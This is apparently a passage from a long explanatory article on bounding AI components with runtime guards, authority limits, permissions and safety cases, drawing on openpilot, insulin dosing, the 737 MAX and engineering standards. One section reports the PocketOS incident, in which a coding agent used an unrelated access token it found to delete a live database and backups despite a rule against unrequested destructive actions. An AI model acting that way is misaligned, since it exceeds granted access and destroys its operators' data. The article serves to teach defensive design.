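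Information can also flow from the guard to the planner. In a separate simulator, the guard sent the missed obstacle's details to a route planner and let it replan before the guard braked. The car reached its goal in 29 of 39 runs. Replanning worked only when the planner changed lanes early enough.

#### Which outputs a guard may use

Bansal and colleagues prove that a guard loses its guarantee if it uses an output that the guarded function also depends on. They model the software as a graph, with an arrow from each part to every part that depends on it. A fault can spread along each arrow with some probability.

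When the obstacle detector works on images that another program has cleaned up, a guard that uses only its own LiDAR method catches every obstacle the detector misses, even when a fault in the clean-up program causes the miss. The chance that a missed obstacle leads to an unsafe driving plan is therefore zero.

Suppose the guard also uses the cleaned-up pictures. The clean-up program fails, and the obstacle detector fails with it. Let q be the probability that the same fault disables the guard, and p the probability that a missed obstacle then makes the driving plan unsafe. The chance of an unsafe plan rises from zero to p × q, which is 0.1 if p is 0.5 and q is 0.2. The guarantee is lost whenever p and q are both above zero, because one fault can now disable both the detector and its guard.

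Lane detection is different because it and the obstacle detector don't depend on each other. If only the obstacle detector fails, the lane boundaries are still correct and the guard still brakes, so the guarantee against this fault is unchanged.

If both fail, the new guard protects the car less than the earlier one. The network might overlook a van in the car's lane and also place the lane boundary too far to one side. The earlier guard would brake for the van. The new one might take it to be in the next lane and only release the accelerator. Let a be the probability that the lane error alone makes the plan unsafe, b the probability that an uncaught missed obstacle does, and c the probability that the lane error misleads the guard. When both faults are present, the chance of an unsafe plan is:

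| Design | Formula | With a = 0.5, b = 0.8, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier guard | a | 0.5 |
| New guard | a + bc − abc | 0.7 |
| No guard | a + b − ab | 0.9 |

Bansal and colleagues accept this loss because neither guard guarantees safety when lane detection fails. How much the loss matters depends on how often the two faults occur together. Lane detection and obstacle detection use the same camera and LiDAR data, so heavy rain could disrupt both, even though neither uses the other's output. The driving tests can't show how likely a joint failure is, since they all took place in clear daylight and assumed correct lane boundaries.

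The guarantee also assumes that all sensors work and that obstacles stand still. It still holds for vehicles moving away from the car, because that leaves the car more room to stop. It doesn't cover a pedestrian who steps into the road or a car that crosses at a junction.

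## Limiting how much a component can do

An *authority limit* is a cap on how large, fast, frequent or lasting an AI component's effect may be, whatever the component requests. The program that enforces the cap doesn't have to judge whether a request is right, so it can be short and easy to test. It also doesn't have to forecast what will happen, as the guard for the car approaching a wall does, so engineers can use it for the many jobs where nobody has a reliable forecast.

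Suppose an AI component controls a pump that adds chlorine to a swimming pool. An engineer could cap five things:

- **Size:** the pump never runs faster than 2 litres an hour.
- **Rate of change:** the flow rises by at most 1 litre an hour each minute.
- **Duration:** each run lasts at most ten minutes.
- **Repetitions:** the pump runs at most six times a day.
- **Total:** the pump adds at most 1 litre a day.

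The first four caps together still allow 1.8 litres a day, because the pump could run six times, adding 0.03 litres while the flow rises and 0.27 litres in the remaining eight minutes of each run. If more than 1 litre would harm swimmers, only the cap on the total prevents that harm. Even with that cap, the component could add a full litre to a pool that needs none.

### openpilot and the attentive driver

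openpilot is driver-assistance software from the company comma.ai. It keeps an ordinary car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead. A neural network works out how to steer, but its commands reach the car only through a separate circuit board called the panda, which runs its own small program, or firmware.

The project's *Safety* page sets two main requirements. The driver must always be able to retake control immediately by pressing the brake pedal or the cancel button, and the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react safely.

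comma.ai's blog post *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* explains how the firmware enforces both. The panda stores a variable that records whether openpilot may control the car. Turning on cruise control switches the permission on, and touching the brake switches it off. Without permission, the panda blocks every control message, whatever the network requests.

To meet the second requirement, openpilot uses only the steering commands that the car's manufacturer provides for driver assistance. These commands already have limits, and the panda adds its own. The limits are necessary because the motor in a power-steering system can be stronger than the driver.

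Some cars allow much more steering force at parking speeds than on a motorway. If software reported a false speed of 5 mph on a motorway, the steering unit would apply the parking limit, and the car could swerve before the driver had time to react. A cap that varies with speed therefore needs a speed measurement that the limited component can't change.

According to the *Safety* page, the steering limits follow two international standards and translate to 0.9 seconds of maximum actuation for a sideways deviation of 1 metre. If the sideways acceleration is constant, it is

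a = 2 × 1/0.9² ≈ 2.5 m/s².

The deviation grows with the square of the time:

| Time before the driver corrects the steering | Sideways deviation |
|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.3 m |
| 0.9 s | 1.0 m |
| 1.5 s | 2.8 m |
| 2.0 s | 4.9 m |

A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres of space on each side. At the maximum, it would cross the line after about 0.8 seconds. A driver watching the road might correct the steering by then, but one who looks up from a phone after two seconds would find the car more than a full lane away.

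The cap therefore works only with an attentive driver. openpilot monitors drivers and warns them when it detects distraction, and comma.ai bans users who weaken this monitoring in their own versions of the software. The blog post claims that none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network. This is plausible for the two rules that the panda enforces, but the panda can't ensure that the driver pays attention.

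The caps also don't help if the network fails to steer when it should, because a request to keep the wheel straight at a bend is within every limit. The blog post treats doing nothing as always safe in a "level 2" system, where the driver supervises all the time and can steer round the bend. A driverless car would leave the road, so it needs a fallback that can steer and stop safely.

Limits on steering also apply when the network is right, so openpilot may be unable to turn the wheel hard enough to follow a sharp bend.

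### Capping doses of insulin

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to lower their blood sugar, but too much can lower it dangerously. Automated systems read a sensor every few minutes and adjust an insulin pump. Most still require the user to report each meal, because the sensor shows a rise only some time after eating.

Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*, tested a neural network that detects unreported meals. It estimates the size of the meal and recommends a dose, which the user confirms on a phone. Several limits apply:

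- The dose falls by 1% of the normal meal dose for every minute since the estimated start of the meal. Detection takes about 25 minutes, so the user gets at most about 75%.
- A maximum dose depends on how much insulin the person needs in a day.
- If the system loses contact with the sensor or the pump, it returns to a steady background dose.

For a meal with 30 grams of carbohydrate, a person who needs 1 unit of insulin per 10 grams would normally take 3 units. The system recommends 2.25 units if the user responds at once, and 1.65 units if the user responds 20 minutes later.

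In the trial, each participant used the new system and a conventional controller in random order, and ate meals without reporting them. Fifteen adults enrolled and 13 completed both parts. The network detected 20 of 24 meals and raised four false alarms. In the four hours after a meal, the new system reduced the time with high blood sugar by 10.8 percentage points, though with so few people the true effect could be anywhere from near zero to 24 points. Time with low blood sugar didn't differ significantly.

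One false alarm shows why a dose cap is useful. A participant had eaten carbohydrate to treat low blood sugar, and the network classified the resulting rise in blood sugar as a meal. Extra insulin could have lowered the person's blood sugar again. A measure of the risk of low blood sugar rose afterwards, but stayed below the level that Mosquera-Lopez and colleagues count as increased risk. They plan to switch off meal detection when a user reports eating to treat low blood sugar.

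The cap reduces the harm from a false alarm but doesn't remove it. If the network detected a 60-gram meal that the same person never ate, they could still receive 4.5 units. The trial also can't show how safe the caps would be on their own, because a person confirmed each dose. Participants or staff changed about half of the recommendations for real meals, usually upwards, and reduced only one.

#### When the network calculates every dose

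A neural network can also replace the whole dosing algorithm. Researchers trained a network to imitate an existing algorithm and compared the two in a trial of 15 adults (University of Virginia [UVA], 2024). Each participant used each system for 20 hours in a hotel, in random order. Their blood sugar was in the target range 86% of the time with the network and 87% with the original. Given identical inputs, the two systems' doses differed by an average of 0.031 units an hour.

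An average difference doesn't limit how far a single dose can be off. In the trial *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025), six adults later used a much smaller network at home for a week. A 2026 review, *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, reports that 99% of this network's small automatic doses were within 0.0317 units of the original algorithm's, and that none differed when blood sugar was low. But if a system gives a dose every five minutes, the remaining 1% is about three doses a day, which a cap would also limit.

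Insulin keeps working for hours, so many small doses can add up to an overdose. In *Full closed loop open‐source algorithm performance comparison in pigs with diabetes*, Lal, Maikawa and colleagues (2021) tested a conventional algorithm that limits each small dose to the lowest of three caps. One cap is the maximum amount of insulin allowed to be active in the body, minus the amount already active. If the maximum is 6 units and 5.2 are still active, the next dose can't exceed 0.8 units.

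### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a flight-control function called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) repeatedly pushed the nose down. MCAS had no learned model, but the limits on any component could have the same flaw.

MCAS was supposed to lower the nose when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too steep. It did this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by at most 0.6 degrees in the original design. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic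 staff, calls this a significant change with dramatic consequences for operation. It cites an international review that found Boeing had not updated some certification documents to describe the extension to low speeds.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2020) describes how the movements added up. MCAS relied on one angle sensor, which gave false readings on both flights. Each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, regardless of its position. The pilots could move it back with a switch, but releasing the switch reset MCAS. If the sensor still showed a steep angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later. Eventually the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the elevator, the hinged part of the tail that they control directly.

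On the Lion Air flight in October 2018, MCAS activated more than 20 times. A Boeing engineer had asked in June 2016 whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague did not think so, but added that a pilot fighting MCAS could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim".

Boeing had already built a version of MCAS with stricter limits for the KC-46, a military refuelling aircraft. This version could move the stabiliser only once per activation and had less power to lower the nose. It used at least two sensors, and pilots could switch it off by pulling back on the stick.

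The safety of the 737 MAX also depended on how quickly pilots reacted. Boeing's records gave a typical reaction time of about four seconds. But in a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and judged the result catastrophic.

The FAA approved a redesigned MCAS that compares two sensors and activates only once each time the angle becomes too steep. MCAS must also stop while the elevator can still move far enough for the pilots to control the nose, which limits its combined effect to what the pilots can counteract. The FAA also required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure.

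### Why small steps need a limit on the total

If each step can change something by at most d, then n steps in the same direction can change it by

n × d.

Twenty movements of 2.5 degrees would total 50 degrees if nobody moved the stabiliser back. Corrections reduce the total but may not be enough. If a pilot undid 2 degrees of every 2.5-degree movement, each cycle would leave half a degree, and ten cycles would leave 5 degrees. (These numbers are an illustration, not data from either flight.)

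An engineer can prevent this with a second cap, D, on the total. At each step, the program allows no more than

min(requested amount, d, D − amount already used).

For example, a shop might let an AI component pay refunds of up to $50 each and up to $1,000 a day in total. After paying $970 in refunds, it can pay at most $30 more that day. Without the daily cap, it could pay out $100,000 in 2,000 refunds of $50, each within the per-refund limit.

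If the counter resets at midnight, the component could pay out $1,000 just before midnight and another $1,000 just after. Applying the limit to every 24-hour period prevents this. If the shop runs ten copies of the component, they need to share one counter, or they could pay out $10,000 a day between them. The component must also have no way to reset the counter.

The right cap depends on how long an error could go unnoticed. If someone checks the refunds once a week, a component with a daily cap of $1,000 could lose $7,000 before anyone stops it. The shop can reduce this loss by lowering the cap or checking more often.

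### Permissions for software agents

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a program that edits files or rents servers. It can act much faster than people can check its work. If an agent gets stuck in a loop and makes a one-cent request every second, it spends $864 in a day. A daily cap of $5 would stop it after 500 requests, or just over eight minutes.

But some actions can do enormous damage the first time they are taken. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its main database to one such action on 24 April 2026. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and other reports rely largely on the account of PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. The company was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

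The agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when a login credential failed to match. It looked for a way round the problem and found an access token, a code that lets a program use an online service, in an unrelated file. Security Boulevard's *Nobody Asked AI to Delete Anything* (2026) explains that PocketOS meant the token only for managing web domains, but it gave full control of the company's account with Railway, its cloud provider. In nine seconds, the agent used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database, along with the backups, which Railway kept on the same volume.

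The agent's instructions had included a rule against destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. Crane said in The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’*, "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing." A rule in the instructions makes a deletion less likely, but a token without permission to delete prevents any deletion using that token. The agent later wrote that it had guessed instead of checking, but this is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because a language model can write a plausible account of its actions whether or not the account is true.

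Reports differ on how much data PocketOS recovered. Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* says the company got its data back two days later. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* says PocketOS couldn't fully recover the data from the previous few months.

Several limits could have changed the outcome, but a cap on the number of actions wouldn't have helped:

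| Limit | How it works | Likely effect at PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | The agent can look at data but can't change it | Railway would have refused the deletion |
| Narrow permissions | Each token works for one task and one environment | The domain token couldn't have reached the database |
| Rate and spending caps | The agent can make only so many requests or spend so much money | None, because one request did the damage |
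| Reversible actions | Deleted data stays recoverable for a fixed period, such as 30 days | Staff could have restored the database |
| Approval | A person must confirm each irreversible action | Someone could have refused the request |

The limits have to cover every credential the agent can find. Giving the agent its own read-only token wouldn't have protected the database while the more powerful token was still in a file the agent could read.

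An agent with read-only access to customer records can still leak them if it can also send emails. An engineer may also have to restrict which records the agent can read or which addresses it can email.

Making actions reversible lets the agent work without waiting for a person. A program can move files to a recycle bin instead of deleting them, or hold outgoing emails for ten minutes. But the agent must not be able to empty the bin or shorten the delay. Backups need the same protection, so they belong in a separate account that the agent can't access.

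Approval suits actions that nobody can undo, such as paying a stranger or permanently deleting data. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) quotes a post in which Crane complained that Railway hadn't even required anyone to type "DELETE" to confirm. That would be a poor safeguard against an agent, which could type the word itself. The request should go to a person through a channel that the agent can't use, and it should state exactly what the action would destroy. If people have to approve every harmless step too, they may stop reading the requests.

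## How a bound supports a safety argument

A guard or an authority limit makes a system safer only if it stops outputs that would have done harm. Engineers argue that it does so in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of a safety case. A *claim* is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the lander starts braking in time". *Evidence* is a test result, a proof or another fact that people can trust. The *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim.

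The safety argument for a bounded AI component starts with a hazard and the outputs that could cause it. It then covers the bound that stops those outputs, the evidence that the bound works, and an estimate of the risk that remains.

### A worked example: landing on the Moon

The machine learning handbook from ECSS (2024), the body that writes European space standards, uses a lunar lander as an example. A learned model estimates the height above the surface, and the lander fires its engine when the estimate falls to a set value. Firing too late makes the lander crash, which is worse than firing too early and burning extra fuel, as long as enough fuel is left.

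ECSS recommends finding such failures with a *failure modes and effects analysis*, in which engineers list the ways each part can fail and trace what each failure does to the whole system. A model's output can be missing, wrong, late, out of range or of the wrong type. Engineers can do most of the analysis before they know how the model will work, because it concerns the model's interface and the effects of its failures.

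With some invented numbers, the argument for the lander could go like this:

1. **Hazard.** The engine starts too late. At 2,500 metres the lander is falling at 100 m/s, and the engine can slow it by 2 m/s every second. It needs 100²/(2 × 2) = 2,500 metres to stop, so this is the last safe moment.
2. **Intolerable output.** The model's estimate is more than 10% above the true height. The flight program starts the engine at an estimated 2,750 metres, so with an error of 10% the true height is still 2,750/1.1 = 2,500 metres.
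3. **Bound.** A radar with conventional software also measures the height, to within 2%. If the model's estimate is more than 7% above the radar's, the program uses the radar's instead.
4. **Proof and tests.** The radar's reading is at most 1.02 times the true height, and an accepted estimate is at most 1.07 times the radar's reading. The height used is therefore at most 1.07 × 1.02 = 1.0914 times the true height, which is within the limit of 1.1. Tests have to show that the program makes this comparison correctly and that the radar really is accurate to 2% over lunar ground.
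5. **Remaining risk.** The radar could read too high at the same time as the model, the comparison could come too late, or the engine could be weaker than expected.

As with a Simplex guard, retraining the model doesn't affect the proof. But the proof only shows that the engine won't start too late. If the model outputs an estimate of 2,000 metres when the lander is at 6,000, the guard accepts it because it isn't too high. The engine then fires too early, and the lander may run out of fuel. This hazard needs a separate argument and a lower limit on the estimate.

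The choice of fallback also affects both hazards. In a 2023 draft of its *Machine learning qualification handbook*, ECSS suggested that the system could trust the shorter distance when two measurements disagree. This protects against a late start, but one faulty instrument could then start the engine early. In the published handbook, ECSS instead suggests trusting the conventional algorithm, even though it may be less accurate.

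### Combining the failure probabilities

Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, propose using a model's error rate to calculate the probability of a hazard, then comparing the result with a *tolerable hazard rate*, the highest rate considered acceptable.

Call each occasion on which the system needs a correct output a *demand*. For the lander, one landing is one demand. Suppose the model gives an intolerable output once in 1,000 demands and the guard misses one in 10,000 of these outputs. If the two fail independently, the chance that a bad output gets through is

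1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000.

Now suppose that 1% of the bad outputs have a cause that also blinds the guard, such as a voltage drop that disturbs both instruments. This is a *common-cause failure*, where one cause makes a component and its safeguard fail together. Let p be the probability of a bad output, c the share of bad outputs with such a cause and m the probability that the guard misses any of the others. The chance that a bad output gets through is then

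p × (c + (1 − c) × m) = 0.001 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.0000101,

or about one in 100,000. That is a hundred times worse than the estimate that assumed independence.

| Share of bad outputs that also blind the guard | Chance that a bad output gets through |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10 million |
| 0.01% | 1 in 5 million |
| 0.1% | 1 in 910,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 99,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 |

When the share is 1%, a guard that is ten times better at catching the other bad outputs only reduces the chance from 1 in 99,000 to 1 in 99,900. A separate power supply that cuts the share to 0.1% would make the system about nine times safer.

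It is hard to show by testing that a guard misses only a small share of bad outputs. If the guard catches all of 300 bad outputs, engineers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1%. At one bad output per 1,000 demands, collecting those 300 takes about 300,000 demands. Supporting a miss rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30 million. Engineers can speed up testing by feeding the guard false readings in a simulator, but the simulator contains only the shared causes of failure that somebody thought to include.

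The model's error rate is uncertain too. Kaindl and Kramer want to use a theoretical upper limit on this rate along with the measured rate. They acknowledge that such limits assume the training data match the conditions of use, and that the limits for deep networks were still orders of magnitude away from the measured errors. They also point out that two major safety standards, ISO 26262 for cars and IEC 61508-3 for software in general, don't require a failure probability for software. These standards rely on careful development instead.

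### Why failures are rarely independent

The classic evidence against assuming independence comes from Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simple missile-defence problem. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million random tests. Most were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests at least two programs failed together, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced.

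A guard may do better than this because its job is simpler than that of the component it checks, whereas the 27 programs all did the same job. A guard that compares two height readings doesn't face the difficulties of interpreting a picture, but it can still share a sensor, a power supply or a mistaken requirement with the AI component. On Ariane 5, the identical backup unit failed along with the active one.

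Two components can also fail together without sharing a fault, because the same conditions can be hard for both. Suppose a car meets fog on 1% of demands. In fog, its obstacle detector and its guard each fail one time in ten, independently of each other. In clear air, neither fails. Each fails once in 1,000 demands overall, so an engineer who assumed their failures were independent across all demands would expect both to fail together once in a million. In fact, both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of demands, or one in 10,000.

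Different AI models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four choices, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated, even when the models came from different companies. A validator that compares two models' answers can't catch an error that both make.

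To avoid common-cause failures, ECSS recommends never using one learned model to compensate for another ("Do not mitigate ML with more ML"). For some more critical applications, it also suggests that the model and its guard share as little hardware as possible, including power, memory and data connections.

This rule would exclude some useful safeguards, such as the learned failure detector for runway images, which kept the simulated aircraft on the runway more often. An engineer could still add such a detector as an extra layer, but shouldn't multiply its failure rate by the model's as though the two failed independently.

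### What standards and regulators say

Standards bodies have largely accepted the idea of putting a guard around an AI component, but much of what they have published is guidance, and some of the most important documents are still drafts.

The ECSS space handbook calls the guard a *safety cage*, a set of rules that cut off every path to a catastrophic state. A rule can block a change, such as a command to open a valve, or force one, such as closing the valve. ECSS warns that switching to the fallback can itself take the system through unsafe states, so engineers have to check the transition as well.

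Under the ECSS rules, a guard can also loosen the development requirements for the AI component. The rules grade software from A, the most critical, to D. If a failure could lose the mission, as in the lander example, software with no safeguard is in category B. With a safeguard it can drop to C, but if the safeguard is also software, the safeguard has to be in category B. The stricter requirements then apply to the guard instead of the model, and the guard is usually much simpler and easier to verify.

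The handbook is advisory. The 2023 draft said the model and the guard "should" run on hardware that limits shared resources, but the published version softened this to "can". ECSS (2025) also lists a machine-learning software standard, ECSS-E-ST-40-02C, in its chart of space standards.

ASTM F3269 is a practice for using runtime assurance to bound the behaviour of aircraft systems that contain complex functions. It describes a design much like Simplex, with one or more recovery functions as the fallback. The 2017 edition covered only unmanned aircraft, and the 2021 edition extended this to aircraft systems in general. The practice is voluntary unless a regulator or a contract requires it.

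In its guidance on AI that assists or works with people (Concept Paper Issue 2), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects developers to gather evidence about the learning process and then decide whether the remaining risk calls for a separate layer of protection, such as a monitor with a conventional backup. An earlier project by EASA and the company Daedalean treated runtime monitoring as part of the safety assessment. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) describe that project in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* and regard a check that inputs resemble the expected data as essential for any performance guarantee. Their report is expressly non-binding.

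EASA is also writing rules for AI in aviation. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, sets out a general framework in line with the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. A second proposal is meant to apply this framework to each area of aviation. In September 2026, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA was still moving towards these area-specific requirements.

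SAE International and EUROCAE, which write standards for aviation equipment, are preparing a joint standard for systems that use machine learning. SAE calls it ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. Slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) that month gave June 2026 as the publication target, but EUROCAE (2026) still listed the standard as under development in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives a target of 31 December 2026.

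ISO/PAS 8800 covers safety-related AI in road vehicles and includes guidance on building an assurance argument. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish before there is enough agreement for a full international standard. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) applies across industries and describes methods for using a safety function without AI to protect equipment that AI controls. It is a technical report, so it sets no requirements.

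| Document | Field | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ASTM F3269 | Aircraft | Published practice, 2021 edition |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 2 | Aviation | Published guidance |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 3 | Aviation | Draft; EASA took comments until 12 August 2026 |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Aviation | Proposed rule |
| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | Aviation | Draft |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Road vehicles | Published specification, December 2024 |
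| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | All industries | Published technical report, January 2024 |
| ECSS machine learning handbook | Space | Published guidance, November 2024; on ECSS's *Active Handbooks* list |

### The National Academies' conclusions

The National Academies concluded in a 2025 study that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards. They make a significant number of errors, partly because sensors can't detect everything and partly because learning is statistical. Training also tends to trade accuracy in rare situations, which may be the dangerous ones, for accuracy in common ones.

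The study's remedy is to divide the operating conditions into scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing, and to set an accuracy target for each. Developers then collect enough data to meet every target, and a separate team collects its own data to check the result. The component also has to report how uncertain it is, so the rest of the system can act cautiously. For example, a car that can't identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and look again.

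Some assumptions behind this approach can't be checked before the system enters service. A detector for unfamiliar objects works only if its training data vary in the same ways that new objects will, and nobody can know this in advance. A guard that uses a learned model to decide whether conditions are suitable for driving has the same problem, and its mistakes can let the car operate outside the conditions its safety case covers.

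ECSS and the National Academies differ somewhat on how long guards will be needed. ECSS expects new methods to let engineers take AI functions out of the safety cage and rely on formal verification. The National Academies found that verification methods were orders of magnitude behind the perception models then in use, and could not feasibly be scaled up to give meaningful guarantees for large language models. Researchers have since used verifiers to settle questions about some large image classifiers, but only about small changes to a picture, not whether the network recognises a pedestrian in the rain. The National Academies study calls for a new engineering discipline that combines machine learning with safety engineering.

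### Claims that depend on conditions

The claim about the lander was that the height used is at most 9.14% too high as long as the radar is accurate to 2%. Lee and colleagues include *constraint-based* claims like this among the types that a safety case for AI can use. They propose templates that link each type of claim to suitable arguments and evidence, and apply their approach to an AI system that evaluates tenders for a government. A single case can show that engineers can use the templates, but not that systems built with them fail less often.

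A safety case for an AI system can go out of date quickly because developers discover some of a model's abilities only after training, and an outside provider may update a model without telling the people who use it. After an update, the earlier evidence no longer supports a claim about the model's accuracy, but a claim that rests on a separate guard still holds if the new model doesn't change the guard's inputs or assumptions.

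Other claims give a failure probability for each set of conditions. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides a component's operating conditions into situations, such as rain at night, estimates the probability separately for each, and updates the estimates with results from operation. A company can collect these results safely by running the component without letting it control anything, or by letting it act inside a safety envelope. A bound can therefore help produce evidence for later claims as well as limit harm.

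With no prior knowledge, the estimated success rate in a situation is

(successes + 1)/(trials + 2).

If the system can't determine which situation it was in, it splits the result among the possible situations in proportion to their probabilities. For example, if rain had a probability of 80%, a failure adds 0.8 to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather.

Herd and colleagues first tried the method on 5,000 simulated cycles in eight situations with known failure rates, and the estimates converged on the right values. They then tested a network that detects objects in pictures from cars. These are the results for people:

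| Conditions | People detected | People missed | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% |

The network did badly in fog, which the overall figure does not show. With only 22 cases, the figure for fog is uncertain, but the true rate is very unlikely to be as high as 65%. If the cases were independent, a network with that rate would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of detecting five or fewer of the 22. An engineer could forbid the car to drive itself in fog at dawn and dusk until there is more evidence.

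Detection rates are still hard to estimate for rare situations. The test pictures contained only one truck in fog at night, and the network missed it. The formula gives an estimated detection rate of (0 + 1)/(1 + 2) = 33%, which reflects the lack of data more than the network's ability. The method therefore reports the uncertainty next to each estimate.

The estimates also depend on sorting the results correctly. When Herd and colleagues moved some clear-day results into the fog category, the network appeared to do better in fog. If only 22 of the 4,242 clear-day cases were misplaced under fog, and the network had detected 14 of those people, the estimate for fog would rise from 25% to 43%.

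So far the method covers one component at a time, so it can't yet estimate how often a detector and its guard fail together in fog. Herd and colleagues leave combining components to future work. The experiment also used pictures in which the people were already labelled. Pictures from a car on the road have no such labels, so the car's makers would need another sensor or a later review of the recordings to find out which people the network missed.

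## What output bounds cannot catch

The lunar lander's guard needs only one comparison because engineers can decide in advance which height estimates are unacceptable. No such comparison exists for a letter of legal advice, a research summary or a new computer program. A grammar can force a model to write syntactically valid code, but that code can still do the wrong thing, and nobody can list all the good programs beforehand.

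### Work that nobody can specify in advance

Engineers can narrow the task until software can check the result, or they can ask a person to review each output.

Zheng and colleagues recommend narrowing a language model's role so that it doesn't control a machine directly. Instead, it might read a requirements document and draft a rule, such as one that keeps a robot at least 2 metres from people. Other tools then check that the rule is well formed, that a robot can obey it and that it matches the written requirements. These checks would reject a contradictory rule, but a rule with the wrong distance could pass if the document doesn't specify one. They call for independent checks wherever people can formally specify what is correct, but people can't do that for much of the work they give to language models.

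A legal research tool's output could be narrowed to only case references and quotations, and a program could look up each one in a legal database. This would catch invented cases, which people sometimes miss. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a filing that cited non-existent cases. Neither the lawyer who filed it nor the trial court caught them, and the court relied on them in an order that an appeal court later vacated.

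But a database search can't reveal a relevant case that the tool left out. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) separates errors of *commission*, such as a false quotation, from errors of *omission*, such as a missing precedent. Nothing in the text points to an omission, so a reviewer can find one only by redoing the research.

#### How much reviewers catch

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested human review in a simulation where 20 primary care physicians edited AI-drafted replies to patients. Four of the 18 drafts contained errors (PC Med Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). Physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits, and for a given error, 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal with it adequately (epocrates, *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors*, 2025). All but one sent at least one faulty reply (Medical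 Economics).

Review works much better in some settings. *For the record*, an overview of voice technology in healthcare, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people reviewed speech-recognition notes. A likely reason is that these reviewers could compare the note with what someone had said. A physician who reads a plausible reply to a patient has to work out what a correct reply would say.

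People also find it hard to stay alert for rare errors. *Flow-by-Flow* cites a study in which 1.47% of AI-written clinical summaries contained invented content and 3.45% left something out. At those rates, a reviewer would read about 68 summaries for each one with invented content. A hospital that produced 1,000 summaries a day would still get about 15 with invented content and 35 with omissions.

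AI reviewers have particular trouble with omissions. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that none of them found were all omissions. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so we don't know how many the combined systems would raise. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) points out that the physicians in Biro's study missed omissions and factual errors about equally often, whereas AI judges missed omissions more often than factual errors.

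Narrowing is more dependable where it is possible, because a program can look up references without the lapses that fatigue causes in human reviewers. Narrowing also gives those reviewers more time to look for what is missing.

### A guard that works from a wrong estimate

At 20 m/s, the car approaching a wall needs 33.3 metres to stop. Suppose an AI perception module reports that the wall is 40 metres away when it is really 30. The guard calculates 6.7 metres of spare distance and lets the car continue. But the car would hit the wall at about 6.3 m/s even if it braked fully at once.

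A safety margin can cover errors of a known size. If the guard subtracts 10 metres from every reading, it brakes in time despite this error. But the margin also lowers the highest permitted speed from 21.9 to 19.0 m/s when the module correctly reports 40 metres. No margin helps if the module doesn't report the wall at all.

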